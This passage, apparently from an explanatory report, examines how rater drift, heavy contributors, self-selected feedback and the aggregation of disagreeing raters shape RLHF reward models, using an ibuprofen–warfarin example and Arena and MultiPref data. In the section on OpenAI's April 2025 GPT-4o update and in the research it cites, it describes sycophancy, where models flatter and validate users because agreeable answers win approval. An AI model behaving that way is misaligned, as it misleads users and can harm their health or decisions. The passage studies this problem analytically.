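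The timing of the repeats also matters. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. These are judgments of single phrases, not preference data. Each researcher saw 80 of the items a second time without being told they were repeats. One gave the same label to 76% of them and the other to 84%. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", with no clear trend in either direction.

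One of the two researchers found 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The repeated items can't show whether this was drift, because each appeared in the same batch as its original. The other researcher reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and their share rose from about 11.5% in both batches to 17.9% in a later set. The sentences were different each time, so measuring how much the researchers had changed would require repeating items in a later batch.

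Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that drift has less effect on comparisons between old and new papers, because they showed the phrases in random order and a harsher reader is harsher about both. But in preference data, when a rater grows tired of a phrase that only one of two answers contains, the rater's dislike counts against that answer alone.

Placing anchors carefully can help separate the causes of drift. Anchors at the start and end of a session would reveal fatigue, and anchors before and after new instructions would show how far raters had adopted them. To measure whether raters are getting better at the task, a developer could use pairs in which one answer contains a known error. Pairs of equally accurate answers are better for tracking taste. The developer could also give the same anchors to new recruits and long-serving raters in the same week. Any difference might arise because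 people with certain tastes are more likely to stay in the job, so the developer should also check how the long-serving raters judged the anchors when they started.

Anchors can sometimes correct drift too. For each of 18 unchanged models, Chen and colleagues used pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher votes had become, then subtracted this trend from the model's own votes. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction works because voters became harsher about nearly all the models. A growing dislike of long answers would affect some pairs much more than others, so correcting it would require anchors whose answers differ in length.

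Developers may not want to correct every change. If users now expect more from AI, adjusting new ratings to match 2023 standards would train a model to meet outdated expectations. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results by both a fixed standard and the current one. The case for correction is stronger when anchors show that raters choose differently at the end of a shift, because users don't benefit from a model that learns the preferences of tired raters.

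## Which users supply most of the feedback

A rater who gets tired or changes their standards affects the training data in proportion to how many judgments they supply. The most active raters and users, who can be a very small group, therefore have the most influence on what a reward model learns.

### Heavy contributors

In Anthropic's 2022 project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data, an average of around 4% each. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light checking of individual labels, but 20 people is a small group to rely on for that.

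These workers also wrote the questions. The researchers discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times moved on to more obscure topics. Heavy contributors may therefore have influenced both the subjects covered in the reward model's training data and the answers it scored highly.

Volunteer projects can also rely heavily on a few contributors. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset for training chatbots, to which more than 13,500 volunteers contributed. They ranked answers and supplied 461,292 quality ratings, an average of 34 each, but a small number of them contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. The website encouraged heavy use with points and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Some of the points depended on how other volunteers ranked a person's replies, which gave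 contributors a reason to write what the existing community liked.

Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of its most active contributors. In a survey of the volunteers, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. The survey was announced on the project's chat server, and only 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, answered. Active contributors were more likely to see the announcement and reply, so the survey may describe them better than it describes the other volunteers.

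Votes on Chatbot Arena are less concentrated. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, or roughly 55 to 70 votes each, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else. However, the records identify voters by network address, so students who share a university connection could appear as one very active voter, and someone who votes both at home and at work counts as two.

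Heavy voters distort the data only if they judge differently from others, and they did reject both answers slightly more often. Visitors rejected both in 17.1% of all these votes, and in 16.7% after Chen and colleagues removed the most active 1%. The most active 1% must therefore have rejected both answers about 18.5% of the time, which raised the overall figure by 0.4 points. They may also have had different preferences when they picked a winner, which these figures don't measure.

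### Most users never click

Ordinary chatbot users leave very little feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, through about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Even if each of those conversations had involved a different user, two-thirds of the users would never have clicked.

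People using a coding tool may click feedback buttons less often than people chatting for pleasure, so the rate could be higher in other products. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will collect plenty of clicks at either rate. But users choose when to click, so the feedback its developer receives may not reflect typical use.

The form of the feedback also affects which reactions a developer sees. In public chat logs, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' later messages often contained negative feedback but rarely positive feedback. Dissatisfied users have to explain what went wrong to get a better answer, while satisfied users may leave without commenting. The messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones, possibly because some users were pleased when a model complied with a crude request.

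Users can click a feedback button without explaining why. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier work showing that thumbs ratings and short replies are noisy and sparse, and mostly just accept or reject an answer. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the developer can't tell whether the user found a mistake or just wanted permission to take the tablets.

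### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback contributing to an unwanted change in a model is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI published a short account within days and a fuller one on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

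The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports training the model without the clicks, so how much they contributed is unknown.

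Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two side-by-side answers, and how people use the model. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

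These tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they partly measured the same thing, user approval. If people click thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training on those clicks makes the model more agreeable, which then gets it more clicks in the test. Checking the effects of user approval requires other evidence, such as whether the advice was sound.

OpenAI also had evidence from its internal testers, who are experienced model designers. They know the company's written rules for model behaviour well and spend significant time talking to each new model. Some of them felt that the update's behaviour was "slightly off", but some were more concerned about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

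OpenAI launched an update with good test results despite a few people's negative subjective impressions, mainly because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The testers noticed something that didn't show up in users' ratings, but this is limited evidence for expert judgment. They were trained raters in the sense that they knew what OpenAI wanted, but they weren't specialists in mental health or any other subject the model discussed. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had felt uneasy about most updates, ignoring them this time would have been more reasonable.

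Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This addresses the cause more directly than extra testing does, but it is harder to do because the results of bad advice may take months to appear, whereas a click arrives in seconds.

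Users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also seem to reward some answers that may be bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the model. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

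This does not prove that users liked the risky behaviour itself. Such conversations were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, where people may give more thumbs-up anyway. Many users also clicked before they could know how things would turn out. Some who sent messages drafted by the model later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Risky conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the mix of users leaving feedback may have changed over that time. Similarly, a trend in a developer's feedback clicks may reflect a change in the model or in who is clicking.

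### Who votes on Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) has a different kind of self-selection, because its voters choose to visit a website for comparing AI models. Chiang and colleagues report that voting surged when the site added new models or updated its rankings, as one would expect from an audience that follows AI news.

LMArena argues that anonymous contests and a rotating set of users help reduce bias. Hiding the models' names stops voters from favouring a company they like, but it can't correct for the absence of people who would never visit such a site. The mix of visitors also changes. By January 2024, 77% of the site's conversations were in English. In Chen and colleagues' sample, mostly from later that year, English accounted for 57% of the votes. The samples differ in other ways, but a shift this large suggests that the site's audience had become more international.

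Visitors earn nothing for voting carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) simulated careless voters by replacing 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models it examined moved five places in the ranking. The paper suggests finding such voters by checking whether their rankings of the models agree with other people's. This could work for the most active 1%, but the other voters cast only about 2.5 votes each, far too few to infer a ranking of dozens of models.

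The tastes of Arena's voters matter beyond the site because developers use its data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data Arena had collected. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a test drawn from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain may have come as much from practice on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask as from learning their preferences, but either way, training adapted the model to this group of users.

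Arena's votes can also influence a model without entering its training data. If a company tests many versions and releases the one with the most votes, it selects for the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a stake in how the site treated smaller developers.

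### Hard questions and expert voters

Arena also publishes separate rankings for difficult questions. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an early version, in which a language model labelled more than a million questions by seven criteria, such as whether they required domain knowledge or problem-solving. The rankings still came from ordinary visitors' votes.

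Arena Expert, a newer ranking, launched in November 2025. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes it as containing "only the hardest prompts from expert users". Arena's March 2026 help page also defines it by who wrote the questions, and mentions no check of anyone's qualifications. The person who asks a question on Arena also votes on the answers, so choosing specialist questions probably brings in more specialist voters, though a student who pastes in a difficult exam question could also count as an expert.

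Some models do much better or worse in this ranking. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 in the general ranking and 1545 in the expert one, while Grok 4.1 fell from 1465 to 1440. Arena's scores translate into an expected result, with ties counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

Opus 4.5's expected score against Grok 4.1 is 49% on general questions and 65% on expert ones. Across 139 models, those that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost a median of 9. Several versions of GPT-4o lost between 18 and 39 points.

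LMArena attributes the larger gaps between models to experts' higher standards. But higher standards alone would not change which answer wins, because a stricter voter is equally strict with both answers. Experts might instead care about different things or notice errors that others miss. Harder questions might also reveal differences in ability that any careful voter would see. The gains of reasoning models fit this last explanation, although Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning (85 points) than with it (52).

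Showdown, a ranking by Scale AI, comes closer to selecting voters by expertise. Scale sells data for training and testing models, so it benefits if customers believe that raters' professions matter, but it has records that Arena lacks. People who supply Scale's data get free access to leading models through a chat application, which sometimes asks them to compare two answers. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorted these users into 12 professional groups by the latest job titles on their résumés.

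They then tested whether knowing a user's profession helped predict their choices in 108,176 contests, after accounting for the style of the answers. If profession made no difference, the test statistic would average 209. It was 393, and 305 when they also accounted for the topic of the question. Both results are highly significant, but accounting for topic removed about half of the excess over 209.

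With so many contests, even a small effect can be highly significant. For contests that are close to even, a rough estimate of how much profession typically changes the probability of choosing an answer is:

typical change ≈ √[(test statistic − 209) / (4 × number of contests)]

The difference averages about 2 percentage points before accounting for topic and 1.5 afterwards, but it could be larger for particular models. In 32,535 contests about coding, software engineers rated four versions of Claude 4.5 noticeably higher than people in other professions did.

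Even these results don't isolate the effect of expertise, because professionals and other users ask different questions about the same topic. Gu and colleagues classified 61.2% of medical professionals' questions about medicine as highly difficult, and 50.7% of legal professionals' questions about law. Doctors asked about treating serious conditions, while other users more often asked about exercise, sleep or skin problems. Software engineers may have preferred Claude 4.5 because it was better at the harder tasks they gave it. Other users might have preferred it too if they had seen the same answers.

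Self-selection and heavy use also affect Showdown. Users can skip a comparison or opt out of voting. If a few engineers cast many of the votes, their tastes could be mistaken for those of the whole profession.

Researchers could separate the effects by collecting hard and easy questions from both experts and lay users, then having both groups judge the same answers to all of them. If the ranking changed with the questions but not with the voters, Arena Expert would mainly measure difficulty. Developers would have reason to recruit more experts if the ranking changed with the voters.

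### Do frequent AI users prefer different answers?

Heavy users supply more feedback and also have more experience with AI, which might change what they like. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), a small study, hints at this. It used 16 scenarios about work emails, written by GPT-5, half routine and half novel. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the email they would rather have AI draft.

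Both frequent and infrequent users of AI leaned towards handing over routine emails, but the correlation was weaker for frequent users (0.217) than for infrequent ones (0.298). Lai and colleagues did not test this difference. If each correlation is based on 16 independent scenarios, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.8, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The correlation for all participants together (0.244) was not statistically significant either.

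The difference is even smaller than it looks, because three swaps, each between a routine email and a novel one next to it in the ranking, would remove it. The correlations depend only on how each group ranked the 16 emails, so they can change only in steps of about 0.027, and the two groups are three steps apart.

By contrast, the effort needed to write an email strongly predicted whether people wanted AI to write it (correlation 0.597), and it was the main factor regardless of how often they used AI. The study measured when people want AI to write for them, not which of two answers they prefer, so it gives no good reason to expect frequent users to reward different answers.

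In Chatbot Arena's much larger records, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than people with fewer votes, when compared within the same month and on the same pair of models. Practice may have made them stricter, or strict people may have been more likely to return. Practice seems to play some part, because the same voters' rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month, but by 1.50 after accounting for how many votes they had already cast.

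This shows that experienced voters were harder to satisfy, but not that they preferred different answers. The frequent users who recognised AI articles so well might also come to dislike AI's habits, but most people in the PRISM follow-up still endorsed their earlier wishes two years later. Neither study asked frequent and infrequent users to choose between the same answers.

Scale could investigate this with the data it already has. Its application records both ordinary conversations and votes, so researchers could compare heavy and light users in the same profession who judged the same pair of models on similar questions. They should weight each person equally so that a few very active people do not determine the result for all heavy users. It would be more reliable to run an experiment in which both groups see identical answers, including some that are flattering or needlessly long, and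 check which group chooses the flattering or long ones more often.

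## How a reward model combines raters who disagree

A standard reward model's training data don't identify the raters, so when experts and lay raters prefer different answers, the model effectively averages everyone's labels. The next stage of training can then make the language model consistently produce the kind of answer that only a narrow majority of labels favored.

### Averaging the labels

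In the ibuprofen example, suppose pharmacists choose the answer with the warning 80% of the time, while lay raters, who often miss the drug interaction, choose it 40% of the time. If pharmacists supply a share s of the labels, the share of all labels that favour the warning is:

P = s × p_E + (1 − s) × p_L

Here p_E is the pharmacists' probability of choosing the warning (0.8) and p_L is the lay raters' (0.4). Training brings the reward model's predicted probability to P, which sets the gap between the two scores:

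r_warning − r_friendly = ln[P / (1 − P)]

With 20% of labels from pharmacists, P is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the gap is −0.08. The reward model ranks the friendly answer first, although four in five pharmacists would choose the warning. The order flips when P passes one half, which happens at:

s = (0.5 − p_L) / (p_E − p_L) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%

Greater agreement among the pharmacists would help only a little. Even if all of them chose the warning, the reward model would still score the friendly answer higher if they supplied fewer than one label in six. Their certainty would not change this, because each pharmacist has only one vote per comparison.

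P depends on each group's share of the labels, which can differ greatly from its share of the raters. Suppose pharmacists make up 25% of raters, enough for a tie if everyone supplied the same number of labels, but each lay rater supplies three times as many labels as each pharmacist. The pharmacists' share of the labels is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 3) = 10%, so P falls to 0.44 and the gap widens to −0.24. A developer could restore the tie by giving every rater equal total weight.

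Taking a majority vote before training further reduces the minority's influence. If one pharmacist and four lay raters judge each pair, the majority vote favors the warning for 46% of pairs, while 48% of the individual labels favor it. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, they avoided this by picking one of the four labels for each comparison at random. Half of MultiPref's labels come from experts, so with the probabilities used here, P would be 0.60 and the reward model would favor the warning.

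These calculations assume plenty of data, groups that judge the same questions, and a reward model flexible enough to match the labels on every pair. A real reward model has to generalise from features it has seen in other comparisons. If raters preferred long, friendly answers in thousands of those, the model may rank the friendly answer first even when pharmacists supply more than 25% of the labels. It can also do better than the overall average suggests, because the question is one of its inputs. If the mix of raters differs between medical questions and poems, it can learn a different standard for each.

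### How training exaggerates small differences

A gap of −0.08 sounds harmless, but the language model doesn't simply copy the raters' proportions. It learns to earn a high score, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun give the exact solution to this trade-off:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", r is an answer's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. For two answers that start out equally likely, the odds of giving the warning after training are [P / (1 − P)]^(1/β). When β is 1, the trained model gives the warning exactly as often as the raters chose it. When β is 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power:

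| Pharmacists' share of labels | Labels for the warning | Score gap | Trained model gives the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 10% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |

Raising the share of pharmacists among the raters from 20% to 30% changes only 4% of the labels, but it more than doubles how often the trained model gives the warning. The five-person majority vote looked only slightly worse than individual labels, but it would cut the model's warning rate from 31% to 14%.

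The table's figures depend on the even start, the chosen β and training that reaches the exact solution. If the starting model already gave the warning 90% of the time, it would still give it 80% of the time after training with 20% pharmacists among the raters, and 45% of the time with 10% pharmacists. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, and developers mix in other reward signals that may favour accuracy. The figures illustrate how sensitive the result can be, but don't predict any particular model's behaviour.

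The same arithmetic applies to the hypothesis about strained raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that training could amplify such a bias once the reward model has learned it. In the earlier illustration, strain shifted an even split to 53% in favour of the validating answer. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give that answer 77% of the time.

A chatbot chooses among far more than two answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general condition for when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's stated belief. To a first approximation, this happens when the starting model's endorsing answers receive a higher average reward than its other answers. A small difference is enough, so raters don't need to strongly prefer flattery. In their computational experiments, such gaps in reward were common and changed the model's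 behaviour in every configuration they tested. They also derive a penalty for agreement that stops training from increasing this behaviour while changing the trained model as little as possible.

### Why a third answer can change the winner

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or the day of the week. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. The model ranks answers by their Borda counts, and an answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes against all the other answers.

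With only two answers, the Borda count simply picks the majority's choice. With three, it can reject an answer that beats both of the others. Suppose pharmacists now supply 60% of the labels, and the reward model also sees a clumsy version of the friendly answer. The pharmacists rank the warning first, the friendly answer second and the clumsy one third. The lay raters rank the friendly answer first, the clumsy one second and the warning third. If everyone votes according to these rankings, the results are:

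| Answer | Against the warning | Against the friendly answer | Against the clumsy answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Friendly | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warning wins both of its comparisons, but the friendly answer has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to the clumsier version of the same answer. The friendly answer's fitted score is about 0.3 above the warning's, so training would favour the dangerous advice even though pharmacists supply most of the labels and all of them reject it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the links between voting theory and machine learning, describes this as a flaw inherited from the Borda count.

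The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. The review cites Dai and Fleisig, who point out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless variations and changes as data collection continues. A reward model might detect that the friendly and clumsy answers contain the same advice, which would limit the effect. But if the language model writes many versions of one kind of answer, comparisons among those versions can still inflate the best one's score.

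The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the pharmacists pretended to prefer the clumsy answer to the friendly one, the friendly answer's average would fall to 40% and the warning would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this makes the method vulnerable to anyone who wants to influence the model. The risk seems greatest with volunteers who have strong views, since a paid rater has little to gain from lying.

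### Votes don't record how much is at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may determine whether they can afford college. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit from the extra text and 20% gain ten, including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but only 20% of users would vote for it.

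When a pharmacist rejects an answer because it could cause internal bleeding, that vote counts the same as one from a lay rater who finds the safer answer's warning slightly curt. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because votes don't contain enough information about how strongly raters feel. Scores from 1 to 10 would contain more, but some raters score more harshly than others. Giving strong feelings more weight is also not always wise, since the people who feel most strongly may hold extreme views.

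The hidden context can also be the instructions raters were given, rather than a difference between the raters themselves. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. Combining feedback from two groups of experts who followed different instructions could produce the same kind of compromise.

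They also trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer, which should be wide where hidden context matters. In one version, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without being given that information. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the best case. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model.

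This caution worked because the two kinds of label differed more on harmful answers than on safe ones. In the ibuprofen example, lay raters dislike the warning and pharmacists dislike the friendly answer, so both answers might have wide ranges. The method can flag the disagreement for a developer to investigate, but it can't determine which raters are right.

### Keeping more than one reward model

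In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training a small set of reward models whose rankings differ in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. If 48% of raters prefer one answer to another, reward models with 48% of the total weight should score that answer higher. Each reward model can then be used to train a separate language model, and a user could see several answers or choose between them.

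On MultiPref and three other datasets, two to four reward models together usually matched the split in the votes better than any single model that always predicts the majority preference. The comparison didn't include an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can also express a 48% preference as a probability. But a language model trained on Bradley–Terry scores would still tend towards one answer, whereas the set of reward models preserves both.

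That is useful for short stories, where readers with different tastes could each get what they like. It is much less desirable for drug safety, because a set of models that reproduced the raters' disagreement would sometimes recommend the dangerous combination.

A developer also can't recover the pharmacists' view from such a set after deleting the raters' identities. The 48% in the example could come from a pool with 20% pharmacists, or from a single population in which everyone is almost undecided. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of raters produce the same percentages, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. A developer who might later want to separate experts from lay raters needs to record who gave each label when collecting it.

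Splitting a reward model into parts doesn't solve this either. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward model for simulated robots four specialised components and blended them differently for each movement. The model had the best average score in all three groups of tasks, though not on every task. Because the blend depends on the movement and not on the rater, the model still averages the preferences of two people who disagree about the same movement.

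### Raters who are reliable on some topics

If developers do keep the identities, they can model how reliable each rater is. A common way is to add a number k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid[k × (r_A − r_B)]

Researchers call k the rater's rationality. When A is better by one point, a rater with k = 3 chooses it 95% of the time, and a rater with k = 0 guesses. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let k depend on the comparison as well as the rater. A pharmacist might have a k of 3 on drug interactions but only 0.2 on poems. If one poem were better by one point, the pharmacist would choose it 55% of the time. A single reliability score would overrate this pharmacist on poems and underrate them on drug interactions.

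Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Four artificial teachers compared attempts, each reliable only for certain kinds of movement. The learner either asked a random teacher or the one with the highest k for that comparison:

| Choice of teacher | Average reward, pole | Average reward, walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 396 | 259 |
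| Most reliable for each comparison | 756 | 890 |

The improvement in walking is clear. The pole results varied so much between the five runs that the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce. Some comparisons were also outside every teacher's speciality, because the two attempts belonged to different kinds of movement. Asking teachers to compare similar attempts raised the walking score slightly, to 950, but lowered the pole score to 580. Favouring pairs that were similar and on which the reward model was uncertain worked well on both tasks (939 for walking and 794 for the pole).

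The experiment shows how much a learner could gain if it knew every teacher's speciality in advance. Developers don't know this about real people, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their early attempts to estimate it suggested that doing so would be hard. Liu, Shi and Sun describe later methods that let a rater's reliability vary by type of question or predict it from the rater's background.

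A deeper limitation is that the model represents lack of expertise as noise. With k at zero or above, a rater chooses the worse answer at most half the time. The lay raters in the ibuprofen example choose it 60% of the time, which would require a negative k. If they are assumed to be noisy, their shared preference for the friendly answer counts as weak evidence that it is better, and enough of these ratings can outweigh the pharmacists' ratings.

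### Estimating reliability from the labels

Developers rarely have the right answers to check raters against, so some methods estimate the answers and the raters' reliability together. Most build on an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. A simplified version for comparisons works like this:

1. Guess the better answer in each comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. Set each rater's reliability to the share of their labels that match the guesses.
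3. Guess again, giving each vote a weight of ln[reliability / (1 − reliability)].
4. Repeat the last two steps until the guesses stop changing.

This works well when most raters are right and a few are careless. The careless ones often contradict the majority, so their votes soon get little weight.

The same algorithm can be applied to a large set of comparisons like the one about ibuprofen, where pharmacists give 20% of the labels and each comparison has enough labels for the 52% majority to show. The algorithm starts by guessing that the friendly answers are better. Pharmacists match these guesses 20% of the time and lay raters 60%. A reliability of 0.2 has a weight of −1.39, so the algorithm counts each pharmacist's vote as evidence for the answer the pharmacist rejected. The next round of guesses therefore favours the friendly answers more strongly.

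If the algorithm had started with the warnings labeled as better, it would have settled on estimates of 80% reliability for pharmacists and 40% for lay raters. Both explanations predict exactly the same votes, so the choice between them depends entirely on the starting point or on outside knowledge about which answers are correct.

In a real dataset, other questions can supply some of that knowledge. Suppose only one comparison in ten is like the ibuprofen one, and the majority is right about the rest. The outcome then depends on whether the pharmacists outperform lay raters on those other questions:

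| Correct on other questions | Estimated reliability | Vote weights | Result for ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists 95%, lay raters 70% | 87.5% and 69% | 1.95 and 0.80 | Warning wins |
| Both groups 85% | 78.5% and 82.5% | 1.30 and 1.55 | Friendly answer wins |

The algorithm gives pharmacists enough weight to overrule the majority on some questions if they are noticeably better than other raters at questions the majority gets right. But if their knowledge matters only on questions the majority gets wrong, the algorithm lowers their weight when they answer correctly. Including a few comparisons whose correct answers have been verified would help in that case, as long as lay raters usually get some of them wrong.

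### Reliability weighting on MultiPref

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt this approach to language models. Their method uses the model it is training to guess which answer is better. For each label, it calculates a confidence c that the rater chose correctly:

c = p × η / [p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)]

Here p is the model's current probability that the rater's chosen answer is better, and η is the rater's estimated reliability, which starts at 0.9 for everyone. The method trains the model towards the chosen answer with weight c and towards the rejected one with weight 1 − c. It then moves its estimate of each rater's reliability towards the average confidence in that rater's recent labels, and repeats.

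In ordinary direct preference optimization, a label pulls on the model with strength 1 − p, so it pulls harder the more it contradicts the model. Under RE-PO, the strength is c − p. If a pharmacist chooses the warning while the model is undecided (p = 0.5), the pull is 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the model is 99% sure that the friendly answer is better, the pull is only 0.07 instead of 0.99. If the pharmacist's reliability falls below one half, the label moves the model toward the answer the pharmacist rejected.

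A rater's estimated reliability therefore measures agreement with a model that has learned mostly from other raters. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true reliabilities if the model's preferences are perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could cause the method to go wrong, but they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

MultiPref records who gave each label, so it offers a realistic test. Cao and colleagues trained two small, now-dated models on it and measured how often an LLM judge preferred their answers to a reference model's on a benchmark called AlpacaEval 2:

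| Model | Adjusted for length: ordinary → RE-PO | Unadjusted: ordinary → RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% → 41.1% | 39.3% → 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% → 31.8% | 26.4% → 28.8% |

The length-adjusted gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points with a different LLM judge, so they don't depend on one judge. Most raters ended up with a reliability near 1, and a minority with a much lower one.

Cao and colleagues don't say whether that minority contained more experts or more crowdworkers, although they could check this in MultiPref. The benchmark can't settle this because it relies on LLM judges, and Jha found some evidence that such judges agree more with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts. A method that discounted the experts could conceivably score higher for that reason.

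It is also possible that RE-PO simply removed careless labels. In another dataset, where the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one rater, RE-PO assigned a confidence of 0.04 to a label that preferred a rambling answer to a short, correct one. When they corrupted labels at random, its reliability estimates closely followed the true values. But random errors are easier to detect than shared ones, so a better test for expert minorities would have most of the simulated raters make the same mistake.

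The size of the gains may also depend on tuning. In an experiment on that other dataset, Mistral 7B scored 35.5% when reliability started at 0.9 but only about 31% when it started higher or lower, compared with 28.5% for ordinary training. Cao and colleagues used the best-scoring value in their main experiments.

### A model trained on pooled lay ratings

The PRISM follow-up study shows the effects of training on an average of many people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained on preferences. They trained it further on ratings given in 2023 by 1,500 people from 75 countries, who were not selected for expertise. One version learned from the pooled ratings by ordinary direct preference optimization. Another also learned a short numerical profile of each rater, so that it could adapt its answers to the person using it.

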